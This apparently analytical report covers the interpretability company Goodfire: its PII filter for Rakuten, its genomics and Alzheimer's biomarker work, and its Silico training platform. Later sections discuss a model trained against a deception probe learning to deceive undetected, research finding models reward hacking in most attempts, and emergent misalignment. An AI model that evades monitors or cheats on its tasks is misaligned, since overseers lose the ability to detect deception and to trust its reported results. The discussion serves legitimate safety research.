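Goodfire's best documented customers and partners wanted it to detect something in a model's activity or to find out what a model had learned. Rakuten needed to detect personal data in its customers' messages. The biomedical organizations Arc Institute, Prima Mente and Mayo Clinic wanted to know what AI models of DNA had learned. Goodfire did this work with probes and SAE features, and none of the main results depends on steering.

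### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, and its AI agents receive messages that may contain names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* dates the partnership to 2024 and describes the aim as keeping this data from the companies that provide the language models. The filter for this data had to check every message, so it had to be fast and cheap. It also had to work in English and Japanese and miss as little personal data as possible.

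Rakuten did not want to train the filter on customers' real personal data, so Goodfire used synthetic messages. Goodfire had no access to the real messages and couldn't predict how they would differ. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal details.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which staff of both companies wrote in October 2025, explains the method. A second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the model that answers the customer. The software cuts the message into chunks of up to 128 tokens and records the activity $h$ of each token at a middle layer. It then computes

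$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h), \qquad p = \mathrm{clf}(z)$$

The first step is an SAE encoder with 32,768 features, where TopK keeps only the strongest activations. The second step, clf, is the probe. Goodfire used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on whether the token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Rakuten learns nothing about its main model from the probe, which reads only the smaller one. This separation is a commercial advantage because, unlike Ember's steering, a filter like this can be placed in front of any model, even a closed one.

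The SAE probe held up much better on real messages than a probe on raw activity. This surprised Goodfire, since most earlier research, including Google DeepMind's, had found the opposite. Goodfire suggested three possible explanations. The gap between synthetic and real messages may have been unusually large. Goodfire's SAE was also small for its model, which may have kept it from splitting concepts into too many pieces. And many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The SAE probe had no advantage in a test on English alone, which gives the last explanation some support. Other customers may not get the same result as Rakuten, since the February 2026 show notes for the Latent Space interview listed personal data among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activity.

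Goodfire also compared the probe with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that it fine-tuned for the task. The two were equally good at marking the exact start and end of each personal detail. DeBERTa did better on a looser test, which counted a detail as found if the method flagged at least half its tokens. The customer story nevertheless advertises "best-in-class recall", where recall is the share of personal details the filter catches.

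### What the cost comparison leaves out

The most striking numbers come from a comparison with prompting. Many companies classify text by asking a large language model to judge it. Goodfire scored both approaches by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

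When Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data, the model scored 51%, while the SAE probe on the same model scored 96%. If the probe's precision and recall were equal, it would still miss about four in every hundred personal details.

GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe when Goodfire prompted them, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much (15 times, according to the customer story) and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic run those models, so using them to look for personal data would normally mean sending the companies the data that Rakuten wanted to keep from model providers. A more realistic alternative is a model on Rakuten's own machines, such as the fine-tuned DeBERTa, which was at least as accurate as the probe and is probably cheaper to run than Llama.

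Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes are easy to add. Once the second model is running, another probe takes almost no extra compute and leaves the existing ones unchanged, while a fine-tuned model needs more training, or another model beside it, for each new task. This is a good argument for a company with twenty things to check, but the published Rakuten system checks for four kinds of personal data, which a single fine-tuned model can handle.

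Goodfire says that Rakuten deployed the filter on its agent platform and that this was the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model. Rakuten co-wrote the research post, which makes the claim more credible than an ordinary testimonial. The February 2026 show notes also describe the system as in production. Goodfire has not published how many messages the filter checks or how much personal data still gets through.

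### Safety, compliance or saving money

The Rakuten filter protects people from a danger that comes from where Rakuten's software sends a message. That danger would exist even if every model involved behaved perfectly, so "safety assurance" is a poor description of the filter, although Goodfire presents it as a way to make AI more reliable and trustworthy.

Legal compliance is a better explanation than cost for why Rakuten wanted a filter. Privacy laws restrict how companies share customers' data, and Goodfire argues that its method suits businesses with "dozens of nuanced compliance requirements". Rakuten's exact reasons are not public, and a retailer also has its reputation to protect. Cost only helps explain why Rakuten might choose a probe over a large model. Of the four kinds of sale, this is closest to capability improvement, because Rakuten got a detector that does a routine job more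 accurately and cheaply than prompting the same model.

The technique could still be useful for safety. With good training examples, a probe that uses little compute to check every token could look for signs of deception or misuse instead of phone numbers. Some companies also want to know why a model misbehaved. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand security breaches the company's AI had caused.

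### Evo 2 and features that biologists already knew

Arc Institute is a non-profit research organisation that builds AI models of DNA. Its Evo 2 model was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in *Nature*. The model can make predictions about DNA and generate more of it. Arc wanted to know what Evo 2 had learned, and Goodfire wanted to show that its methods worked on something other than language.

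Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, from February 2025, describes features that correspond to biological structures. Goodfire found them by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 26 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. People can't label these features by reading the passages that activate them, as they would with English text, so Goodfire compared where each feature was active with existing maps of genomes.

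| Feature | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Coding sequences | DNA that holds instructions for building proteins |
| Exon–intron boundaries | Junctions between the coding and non-coding parts of a gene |
| Alpha helices and beta sheets | Common shapes within a folded protein |
| tRNA and rRNA | RNA molecules that help to make proteins |
| Prophage and CRISPR elements | DNA in bacteria that derives from viruses |

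The protein shapes are the most impressive entry, because Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, its features for helices and sheets lined up with the protein structure that AlphaFold 3, a separate AI model, predicts for a gene there.

Biologists already knew about everything in the table. This was likely because comparing features with existing maps can only confirm what is on the maps. Goodfire hoped this work would reveal hidden biological knowledge, but these features are evidence that Evo 2 rediscovered known biology. A scientific customer would want to see that evidence first, and would then pay for new discoveries.

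Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, independently tested the feature for prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. They ran Evo 2 and its SAE on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature was active in the right places in some genomes and noisy in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier they trained on Evo 2's activity and about 0.79 for geNomad, the best existing tool. That is a respectable score for a feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but geNomad is the better choice for a laboratory that only wants to find them.

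Goodfire also tried steering Evo 2. It saw early signs that steering could guide the model towards new protein structures, but found this considerably harder than steering a language model. The commercial argument for steering is better here than for chatbots. Users can't ask Evo 2 in English for a protein with a certain shape, so steering would not have to compete with a well-written prompt.

### Reading an Alzheimer's signal out of Pleiades

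Prima Mente uses AI to study brain diseases. Its 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, analyses DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The analysis includes methylation, chemical marks on the DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports a success rate of 89% for detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when the company combined Pleiades with protein tests.

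Prima Mente did not know which signals its model was using, and this mattered commercially, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, and could test only some in its laboratory. It had to choose specific ones before seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also wanted ideas for drugs and for improving the model. Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team just as the model finished training.

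Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, shows how they narrowed the search.

1. They trained probes on the model's last layer to see which facts about a DNA fragment it had kept. The probes recovered the fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its position in the genome less well.
2. They trained an SAE on the same layer and calculated how strongly each feature affected the final diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length.
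3. They plotted how the model represents length and found a U-shaped curve that bent differently at certain lengths. One was 167 letters, which is about how much DNA goes with a single nucleosome, the protein spool that DNA winds around in a cell.
4. They left Pleiades aside and measured fragment length directly, using seven measures in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the patients, kept the 11 candidates that proved useful in at least 90% of the samples, and built a simple statistical formula from them.

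In the third step, Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 letters as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another, so the exact shape of the curve deserves little weight, but the conclusion does not depend on it. The fourth step matters most because it turns a finding about a model into a claim about blood that other scientists can test without the model.

Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's. Goodfire had expected methylation to be the main signal.

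### How far the biomarker has got

Goodfire built the formula with data from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate group. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, which would be 0.5 with random guessing.

| Signals in the formula | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
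|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than the two kinds of signal that earlier researchers had reported, but the intervals are wide and overlap heavily. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, the AUROC would be based on $12 \times 13 = 156$ comparisons between a patient and a healthy person. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change 13 of those comparisons and lower the AUROC by 0.08.

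The formula did no better than chance on a group of people with Parkinson's, scoring 0.51. Goodfire suggests the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to brain diseases, but differences in how laboratories collected the samples could also explain the result. Goodfire raises a similar concern about the main result, where fragment length might reflect how staff collected the data rather than the disease.

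The biomarker has passed one small test on new people. In January 2026, Goodfire said larger studies were under way. Prima Mente is still validating the biomarkers experimentally, so they aren't ready to be used as a diagnostic test.

Goodfire's deal with Prima Mente is mainly a discovery sale, since Prima Mente wanted to learn something from its model, but it is also partly an assurance sale. A regulator deciding whether to approve a blood test will care whether the test tracks the disease or a quirk of the data. On *Life Sciences*, its sales page for this market, Goodfire offers to check this for other firms' models. If Prima Mente passes the findings to the FDA, they will reach a regulator that can block the product, which is unusual among Goodfire's known deals.

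### Mayo Clinic and 4.2 million gene variants

In September 2025 Goodfire announced a collaboration with Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit US hospital and research organisation. They planned to examine AI models of the genome for new biomarkers, and to check whether the models' predictions could be justified to doctors. The main public result is the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), a free website launched in April 2026.

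EVEE addresses a common problem in genetic testing. If a child with an unexplained illness has a rare variant (a small difference in the DNA), a genetic counsellor looks it up in ClinVar, a public database. ClinVar lists the health effect of about 2 million of its 4.2 million variants as uncertain.

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes two kinds of probe on Evo 2. One predicts whether a variant causes disease by comparing the model's activity on the normal sequence with its activity on the altered one. It retains information about which patterns occur together, which most probes of this kind lose by averaging the activity over the whole sequence.

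The other probes look for known biological structures, such as splice sites, where a cell cuts and rejoins its RNA copy of a gene. EVEE runs each probe on both sequences and calculates the difference:

$$\Delta_k = p_k(\text{variant}) - p_k(\text{normal})$$

Suppose the splice-site probe gives 0.9 for the normal sequence and 0.2 for the altered one. The difference of $-0.7$ suggests that the variant destroys a splice site, so the cell may assemble the protein incorrectly. A language model then uses the differences from all the probes, along with facts about the gene, to write an explanation.

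The disease probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants. (The abstract of the preprint, *EVEE*, gives 833,000.) It reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it had not trained on. It did better than existing tools, some of which cover only variants that change a protein's amino acids. The scores are excellent, but Goodfire could calculate them only for variants whose effects experts had already judged. A family would need EVEE for the uncertain variants, which are probably harder to classify.

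The explanations have weaker support. Another language model graded them on 154 well-understood variants and gave an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without Evo 2's predictions. The improvement suggests that the probes contribute something, but doctors did not grade the explanations. The probes are also limited to mechanisms that biologists already know. Goodfire calls the predictions hypotheses that need experiments, and AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes them as research outputs, not diagnoses.

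### Who pays whom

Goodfire's work with these four organisations and with Radical AI, its materials science partner, has no published price or contract value, so who pays whom is partly a guess.

| Organisation | How Goodfire presents the work | Likely direction of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Customer story; Goodfire supplied the Ember platform | Rakuten to Goodfire |
| Prima Mente | Customer story; Goodfire supplied the Ember platform and embedded its researchers | Prima Mente to Goodfire |
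| Arc Institute | Research collaboration | None known |
| Mayo Clinic | Research collaboration | Possibly to Mayo Clinic; payment to Goodfire unknown |
| Radical AI | Partnership | None known |

Rakuten is the best evidence of revenue, because it had a business need and used the result. But a "customer story" is marketing and may not reflect a full-price sale. Prima Mente is weaker evidence, because Goodfire gained a publishable discovery from the work and might have accepted that as partial payment.

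The Arc Institute work looks like an academic collaboration. Goodfire's three founders co-wrote the Evo 2 paper, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2* lists the company as a collaborator alongside several universities. Goodfire also gained lasting value from the work, since it later built EVEE on the openly available Evo 2.

Mayo Clinic is the only case with a public statement about money, and that statement concerns what Mayo might earn rather than what it pays. Mayo disclosed in the announcement that it has a financial interest in the technology and will put any revenue it receives towards its non-profit mission. The interest could be shares, royalties or something else, and Mayo may also pay Goodfire. Mayo's business newsletter included EVEE among its top headlines that May and described Goodfire as a research startup, but did not mention a purchase (Mayo Clinic, 2026).

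Ember's old price list suggests that Goodfire would have earned little from Rakuten by charging per token. Suppose each of Rakuten's 44 million monthly users sent one message of 100 tokens a month. At Ember's list price for Llama 3.1 8B, the bill would be

$$44{,}000{,}000 \times 100 \times \frac{\$0.35}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$1{,}540 \text{ a month}$$

The time staff from both companies spent building and testing the filter would have cost far more than that. If Goodfire made money from Rakuten, it probably charged for the project or a licence. The same is likely true of Prima Mente, which needed researchers more than computing time.

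### The case against, and Goodfire's answer

A sceptic could say that Goodfire has been better at attracting well-known partners than paying customers. An announcement with Mayo Clinic is easy to make and impresses investors. Biologists already knew about the Evo 2 features, the Alzheimer's result depends on 25 people in the separate group, and EVEE is free. In the one case where a business used the technology, an ordinary fine-tuned model was at least as accurate.

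Goodfire is fairly open about most of this in its research posts, but less so in its customer stories. It defends the scientific work by arguing that interpretability helps researchers decide what to test first. AI models learn from more data than people can study, so looking inside one may point to a signal that nobody would have thought to try. On this view, interpretability is expected to produce unvalidated biomarkers, which researchers then test in the laboratory.

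A shortlist of candidates is a reasonable thing to sell. Prima Mente could afford to test only a fraction of its candidates, so a shortlist could be worth paying for even if half the entries failed. But it has to be better than one Prima Mente's own scientists could have drawn up from the existing literature. Goodfire's comparison with methylation and cell types was a sensible first test of this, but testing a larger group of patients could still reverse the result.

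## Silico: using interpretability to train models

In 2026 Goodfire moved from adjusting finished models to guiding model training. The effects of training stay with a model wherever it runs, unlike those of an Ember edit. Goodfire built its next product, Silico, around this approach and launched it on 30 April 2026, within three months of withdrawing Ember's public interface.

In its February funding announcement, Goodfire had already said that it was beginning to put more energy into training, and that it used a "model design environment" for its own research and shared it with customers. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) described one component that looks for flaws in a model's training and another that monitors the model once it is in use.

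Silico is for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. This is a much smaller group than the developers who could use Ember, but these companies have much larger budgets. Many of them can't get what they want by prompting, particularly if their model analyzes DNA or controls a robot. They also own the model, so they can give Goodfire access to its internals.

### Intentional design

*Intentional design* is Goodfire's name for using knowledge of a model's internals to guide its training. Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, argued for it in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He criticizes developers for working by guess-and-check. They train a model, test it, change the data or the objective, and train again, hoping that their tests catch everything they care about. He compares this to an open-loop control system, such as a heater that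 runs for an hour whatever the temperature. Interpretability could close the loop by letting developers see what a model is learning during training.

The essay's main example is a text in which the model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, McGrath uses the features of an SAE. For each feature $i$, the calculation is

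$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the feature's activity and direction, as in the steering formula. The gradient $g_t$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's activity would increase its training error fastest. With the usual sign convention, a strongly negative $a_i$ means that more of the feature would reduce the error, so training will tend to strengthen it. Sorting the features by $a_i$ gives a rough list of what the model would learn from the text. In McGrath's example, this includes mathematics and pirate talk, but also encouraging language and a habit of starting sentences with "So".

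A developer could then choose from the list. If a user complains about the pirate talk, software can match the complaint to the labels of the pirate features and stop the model from learning them. McGrath reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the data still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire's rule is therefore not to fight backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change. One way to follow this rule is preventative steering, a published method that McGrath cites as an inspiration. It artificially switches on the unwanted trait during training, so that the weights don't need to change to produce it, and switches it off afterwards.

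McGrath admits there are other ways to get rid of pirate talk, such as training on pairs of pirate and plain solutions to the same problem. The claimed advantage of intentional design is that it needs no extra data and allows a separate choice for every training example.

The same method could also help with safety. Instead of a user's complaint, McGrath imagines using a language model with a written constitution, which would review every training example and select what the model being trained should learn from it. This matters because training data can teach a model things nobody intended. McGrath cites research by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

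For now this is mostly a plan. McGrath says Goodfire's techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours, and broad traits such as caution or wordiness are the easiest. A feature's meaning can also change during training, which would make its label wrong. Training changes a model's weights, but most current tools describe its activity. Goodfire has worked on a method for the weights called SPD, which SiliconANGLE describes as removing parts of a model one at a time to see whether the output changes.

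Intentional design appeals to a company with products to sell partly because customers can check whether it works, usually with a test they already run. Researchers have struggled to agree on how to measure progress in interpretability, and McGrath proposes asking whether the tools make training produce the desired result.

### What Silico does and how Goodfire sells it

Silico provides a workspace for training and debugging models, along with an AI agent that Goodfire calls a "model neuroscientist". The agent plans experiments on the customer's model, runs them and reports the results. It therefore does much of an interpretability researcher's work, although the customer still has to decide whether to believe its conclusions.

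In one example of customer work on its home page, Goodfire helped a robotics team whose model behaved unstably, a problem that prompting would not have helped with. Goodfire looked for information bottlenecks, places in the network where information that later layers need gets lost, and traced the behaviour to brittle features inside the model.

Customers have to request access to Silico. Verdantix, a research firm that covers business software, lists a macOS download for individual researchers, an enterprise version that runs on a team's own infrastructure, and some consulting. The enterprise version matters because a developer may refuse to upload its model weights to a startup, since they may be its most valuable property.

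Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, each customer signs an order form that sets a fee and a usage allowance, with extra charges for exceeding it. The form can also include a trial period, engineers from Goodfire, joint research and agreed deliverables. Prices depend on the contract, so Silico's income is harder to estimate from outside than Ember's. But Goodfire can now charge for a month of expert help even if the customer uses very few tokens.

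Besides the fee, Goodfire gets a permanent licence to use the record of each customer's work in Silico, including prompts, the agent's actions and its analyses, to improve and train its platform, provided that it doesn't identify customers or reveal their confidential information. Customers keep ownership of that record and of their models and data. Every project could therefore make the agent better for the next customer. A growing private record of experiments would also be much harder for a competitor to copy than the SAEs behind Ember, which Goodfire gave away.

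### How a probe becomes a reward

The most detailed public example of intentional design is an experiment on hallucinations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can easily check the answer. Scoring a long answer full of facts takes much more work, because the scorer has to look up each one.

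Prasad and colleagues, all at Goodfire, replaced most of that checking with probes. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights.

1. **Label some claims.** Gemma answered about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, four times each. A much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about five million factual claims and checked them with web search. It found no support for 23% of them.
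2. **Train probes to find false claims.** One probe marks where each claim starts and ends. Another reads Gemma's activity across the claim and estimates the probability that it is a hallucination.
3. **Ask for a repair.** When the estimate is high enough, the software shows Gemma the claim again in a separate conversation. Gemma can maintain the claim, correct it or retract it, and writes a short passage to do so.
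4. **Score the repair.** Another two probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, estimate the probability that the repair worked. Prasad and colleagues had trained them to imitate Gemini's grades.
5. **Update the model.** Training makes Gemma more likely to write repairs that score well.

The reward for a repair is a product of three numbers:

$$R = L \times S \times p_a$$

The original Gemma scores how readable the repair is ($L$) and how well it stays on topic ($S$). The last number, $p_a$, comes from the probe for the action the model chose. Because the numbers are multiplied, a repair that makes no sense scores close to zero even if its $p_a$ is high.

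Suppose Gemma has given the wrong year for a treaty. It could correct the year or retract the claim by saying it isn't sure. With invented scores, a doubtful correction might earn $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ and a clear retraction $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Retracting is the easier way to earn reward, and Gemma was already far better at it before training, when Gemini judged 69% of its retractions successful but only 15% of its corrections. To keep the model from retracting everything, Prasad and colleagues added a constraint that pushed it towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

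In step 4, the probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the repair, not on the model being trained. This matters to the dispute about whether such training is safe.

### Where the 58% comes from

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Goodfire advertises this reduction as the product of interpretability-guided training, but most of it depends on software that runs alongside the model after training.

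| Cause | Share of original hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10% |
| Repairs fix or withdraw false claims | 13% |
| Seeing repairs earlier in its answer makes the model more accurate later | 35% |

A customer who took only the trained weights would get the 10% reduction. To get the rest, the customer would have to keep the probes running, generate 32 possible repairs for each suspicious claim, choose between correction and retraction by a vote across those repairs, and insert the highest-scoring one into the answer. When Prasad and colleagues kept the repairs out of the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The original Gemma, without this training, did about as well when it had the same monitor and its repairs went into the answer. Training clearly helped, but a good part of the benefit was available without it.

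The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. The model corrected 22% of those caught, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly, so it dealt properly with about a third of all the false claims in its answers. About one in seven of the claims the probes flagged was true.

The side effects were small, especially compared with those of steering in other models. The trained model made about 63 claims per answer, as many as the original, so it had not simply become vague. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, except for general knowledge (MMLU), which fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire's home page describes this as "no degradation in standard benchmarks", which is accurate except for the MMLU drop. In rare cases, repeated repairs pushed an answer so far from normal text that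 it became incoherent.

Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes without the grading revealing them. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this worry. There is also good evidence that Gemma's activity contained information about which repairs were good that its own grades did not reflect. When they asked Gemma to grade its repairs from 1 to 10 and used those grades to choose among 256 of them, the chosen repair was right nearly 15 percentage points less often than when the probes chose.

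### Ninety times cheaper than what?

Goodfire advertises the method as costing about 90 times less per repair than a language-model judge. The judge in question is Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using it to score the first 300 of their 360 training steps would have cost $344,064, whereas they spent $3,818 on computing rewards with the probes:

$$\frac{344{,}064}{3{,}818} \approx 90$$

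The 90-fold saving applies to scoring repairs once the probes exist. Making the probes required heavy use of Gemini, which checked five million claims twice each, in batches of ten, for a total of about a million requests with web search. It also graded about 660,000 repairs. Prasad and colleagues could probably have managed with less data, but a customer that trained one model once would still save far less than 90-fold. The saving grows if the customer trains for longer or keeps using the probes after release, as the hallucination system does.

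The comparison also assumes that the task needs a judge that can search the web. Asking Gemma to grade itself would have been cheap, but it gave worse results. Customers whose task has an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, don't need either kind of judge.

### Better materials and cleaner training data

Goodfire's home page also reports a result from materials science. Goodfire gave a diffusion model "a feedback loop from its own internals" and got about 30% more viable candidate materials with the target properties. This would be valuable to a company such as Goodfire's partner Radical AI, because laboratory tests are slow. But the claim deserves much less weight than the hallucination result, because it is a single sentence of marketing that doesn't identify the model or explain what counted as viable. It is also unclear whether the feedback loop was used to train the model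 or to guide it while it generated candidates.

Goodfire's study of training data, published in June 2026, is closer to McGrath's idea of seeing what a model will learn. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, described the study in a September post about its own open models. Ai2 publishes nearly everything that goes into its Olmo models, including Dolci, the collection of examples it used for preference training. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training on hundreds of thousands of them makes a model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer, but nobody can read them all and work out what else a model would learn from them.

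Goodfire developed a method that predicts which behaviours a dataset of preferred and rejected answers will strengthen or weaken before anyone pays for a full training run. It tested the method on a known problem. Preference training had made Olmo 3 more capable, but also more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions disguised as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Because Ai2 had published the individual answers, Goodfire could find these examples, change the data and test whether the model became safer without losing its other gains.

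The method also found a change that nobody would have thought to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. This change is harmless, but it demonstrates the method's value better than the harmful requests do. Safety tests already measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so developers would probably have noticed that problem anyway. A method that finds unexpected changes could find a dangerous one that no test covers.

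The study doesn't show that anyone paid for this work. Goodfire used publicly available materials, and Ai2 had its own reason to publicise the result, which was to show the benefits of releasing training data. Leon Bergen, one of the study's main authors, stressed that Goodfire could change one part of the process at a time and compare the result with Ai2's official models. A commercial customer could give Goodfire the same access privately.

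### The danger of training on a detector

The main objection to intentional design is that it could make interpretability tools unreliable for safety checks. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects deception and trains its model to keep the probe's reading low. The model might become honest, or it might keep deceiving in a way the probe no longer detects, leaving the developer with false confidence in the model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed using interpretability as a kind of final exam for models, but it would be a poor test of a model trained using the same tools.

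McGrath accepts that this is a reasonable worry and that simple versions of the technique do fail this way. Goodfire's first answer is to run the probe on the frozen copy, as it did in the hallucination experiment, so that the learning model can earn reward only through the text it writes. If the probe read the learning model instead, training could raise the reward by changing the model's internal activity while its behaviour stayed the same.

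The results support this answer. Gemini, which judged the text without access to the probes, found that the trained model made 10% fewer false claims. Gemini also rated the repairs higher as training went on. The probes still worked on the trained model's activity. When the detection probes flagged a claim in its answers, they were right 85% of the time. The scoring probes chose repairs equally well whether they read the original model or the trained one, although Prasad and colleagues tested this on only one training run. McGrath adds that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of training.

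Training on a detector's signal therefore doesn't always ruin the detector, but it is much less clear how far this result extends. Training rewarded the model for its scores on the repair probes and never directly for avoiding the probes that detect false claims, so the survival of the detection probes is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is also hard to tell whether they lost any sensitivity. They did very well on the validation data (an AUROC of 0.94) but caught only 56% of false claims in the trained model's answers. These figures measure different things under different conditions, so training may not have caused the gap. Prasad and colleagues also say it is plausible that more training would change the outcome. They trained for 360 steps, on a model far smaller than the leading ones.

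The bigger difficulty is that hallucinations are unusually easy to check. Gemini could look up the facts, which would have shown if the probes had stopped working. A developer that trained on a probe for deception couldn't look up whether the model had a hidden aim, so it would need another way to tell whether the model had become honest. If it had a reliable one, it would have little need for the probe.

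McGrath's second reply is that developers could use one set of interpretability tools for training and keep a different set for testing. This is practical because tools used at every training step must use little compute, while a final test before release can be slow and thorough. McGrath suggests SAEs for training and, for testing, AI agents that investigate the model at length. But he calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. He also points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training made that assumption false, several tools could fail together.

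Goodfire's later work suggests a more cautious way to use probes during training. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about models that cheat on their tasks, for instance by copying a remembered solution instead of working it out. Across three leading open models and three common tests, Goodfire found such cheating in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its probes detected cases that a language model had missed when reading the cheating model's written reasoning. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause a training run or to find faulty tasks that invite cheating, so that developers can fix them. The probes would still influence training, but much less directly than if they were used as a reward. Goodfire is also studying how to keep models from learning to cheat at all, which may lead it to use probes more directly.

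Current evidence suggests that a company can reasonably use feature rewards to make a model more accurate, as long as it checks the results by other means. But if a developer has trained a model using a probe for deception, it shouldn't cite a low deception score from the same probe as evidence that the model is safe.

### Performance first, with some safety

In May 2026 Goodfire's product page advertised five uses for Silico. Most are ways to get a better model.

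| Advertised use | What the customer gets | Kind of sale |
|---|---|---|
| Explain predictions | Whether the model relies on real patterns or on quirks of its data | Discovery, or safety assurance for a regulated product |
| Check the model's health | Warning of undertraining and lost information | Capability improvement |
| Debug failures | The causes of bad behaviour, before release if possible | Capability improvement or safety assurance |
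| Improve behaviour | Better predictions and searches | Capability improvement |
| Learn from less data | A model that copes better with new cases | Capability improvement |

None of the five is specifically about deception, misuse or loss of control, though the terms of use list "monitor" and "align" among the platform's purposes, and some of the debugging work could make a model safer. By September, Goodfire's website divided Silico by type of model rather than type of risk, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

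The examples on Goodfire's home page also emphasize commercial benefits. One mentions the money Goodfire saved by using probes to detect when a reasoning model had already settled on its answer but kept writing out its reasoning. Stopping the model early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The finding also matters for safety, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need to know when that reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reaches its answer.

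Silico is therefore mainly a tool for improving a model's capabilities. Customisation is a smaller part of Silico than it was of Ember, although removing pirate talk would count as customisation, and a customer could use the same method to give its model a house style.

Under the terms, the findings go first to the customer. Goodfire may not disclose a customer's confidential information unless the law requires it, so if Silico found something dangerous in a model, the public would normally depend on the customer to disclose it. An outside auditor would also have to ask the customer which probes it had trained the model on, because the auditor couldn't safely rely on those probes without knowing. Goodfire supplies the platform "as is", doesn't promise accurate results, and limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Such terms are common for business software.

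## OpenAI's takeover talks and assessment contract with Goodfire

On 16 November 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The same day, OpenAI announced that Goodfire's researchers would work inside the company and use their tools on its training runs. OpenAI's leaders had been talking to Goodfire while their staff investigated security breaches caused by OpenAI's own AI. This is the strongest known case of a safety problem creating demand for interpretability.

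### The takeover talks

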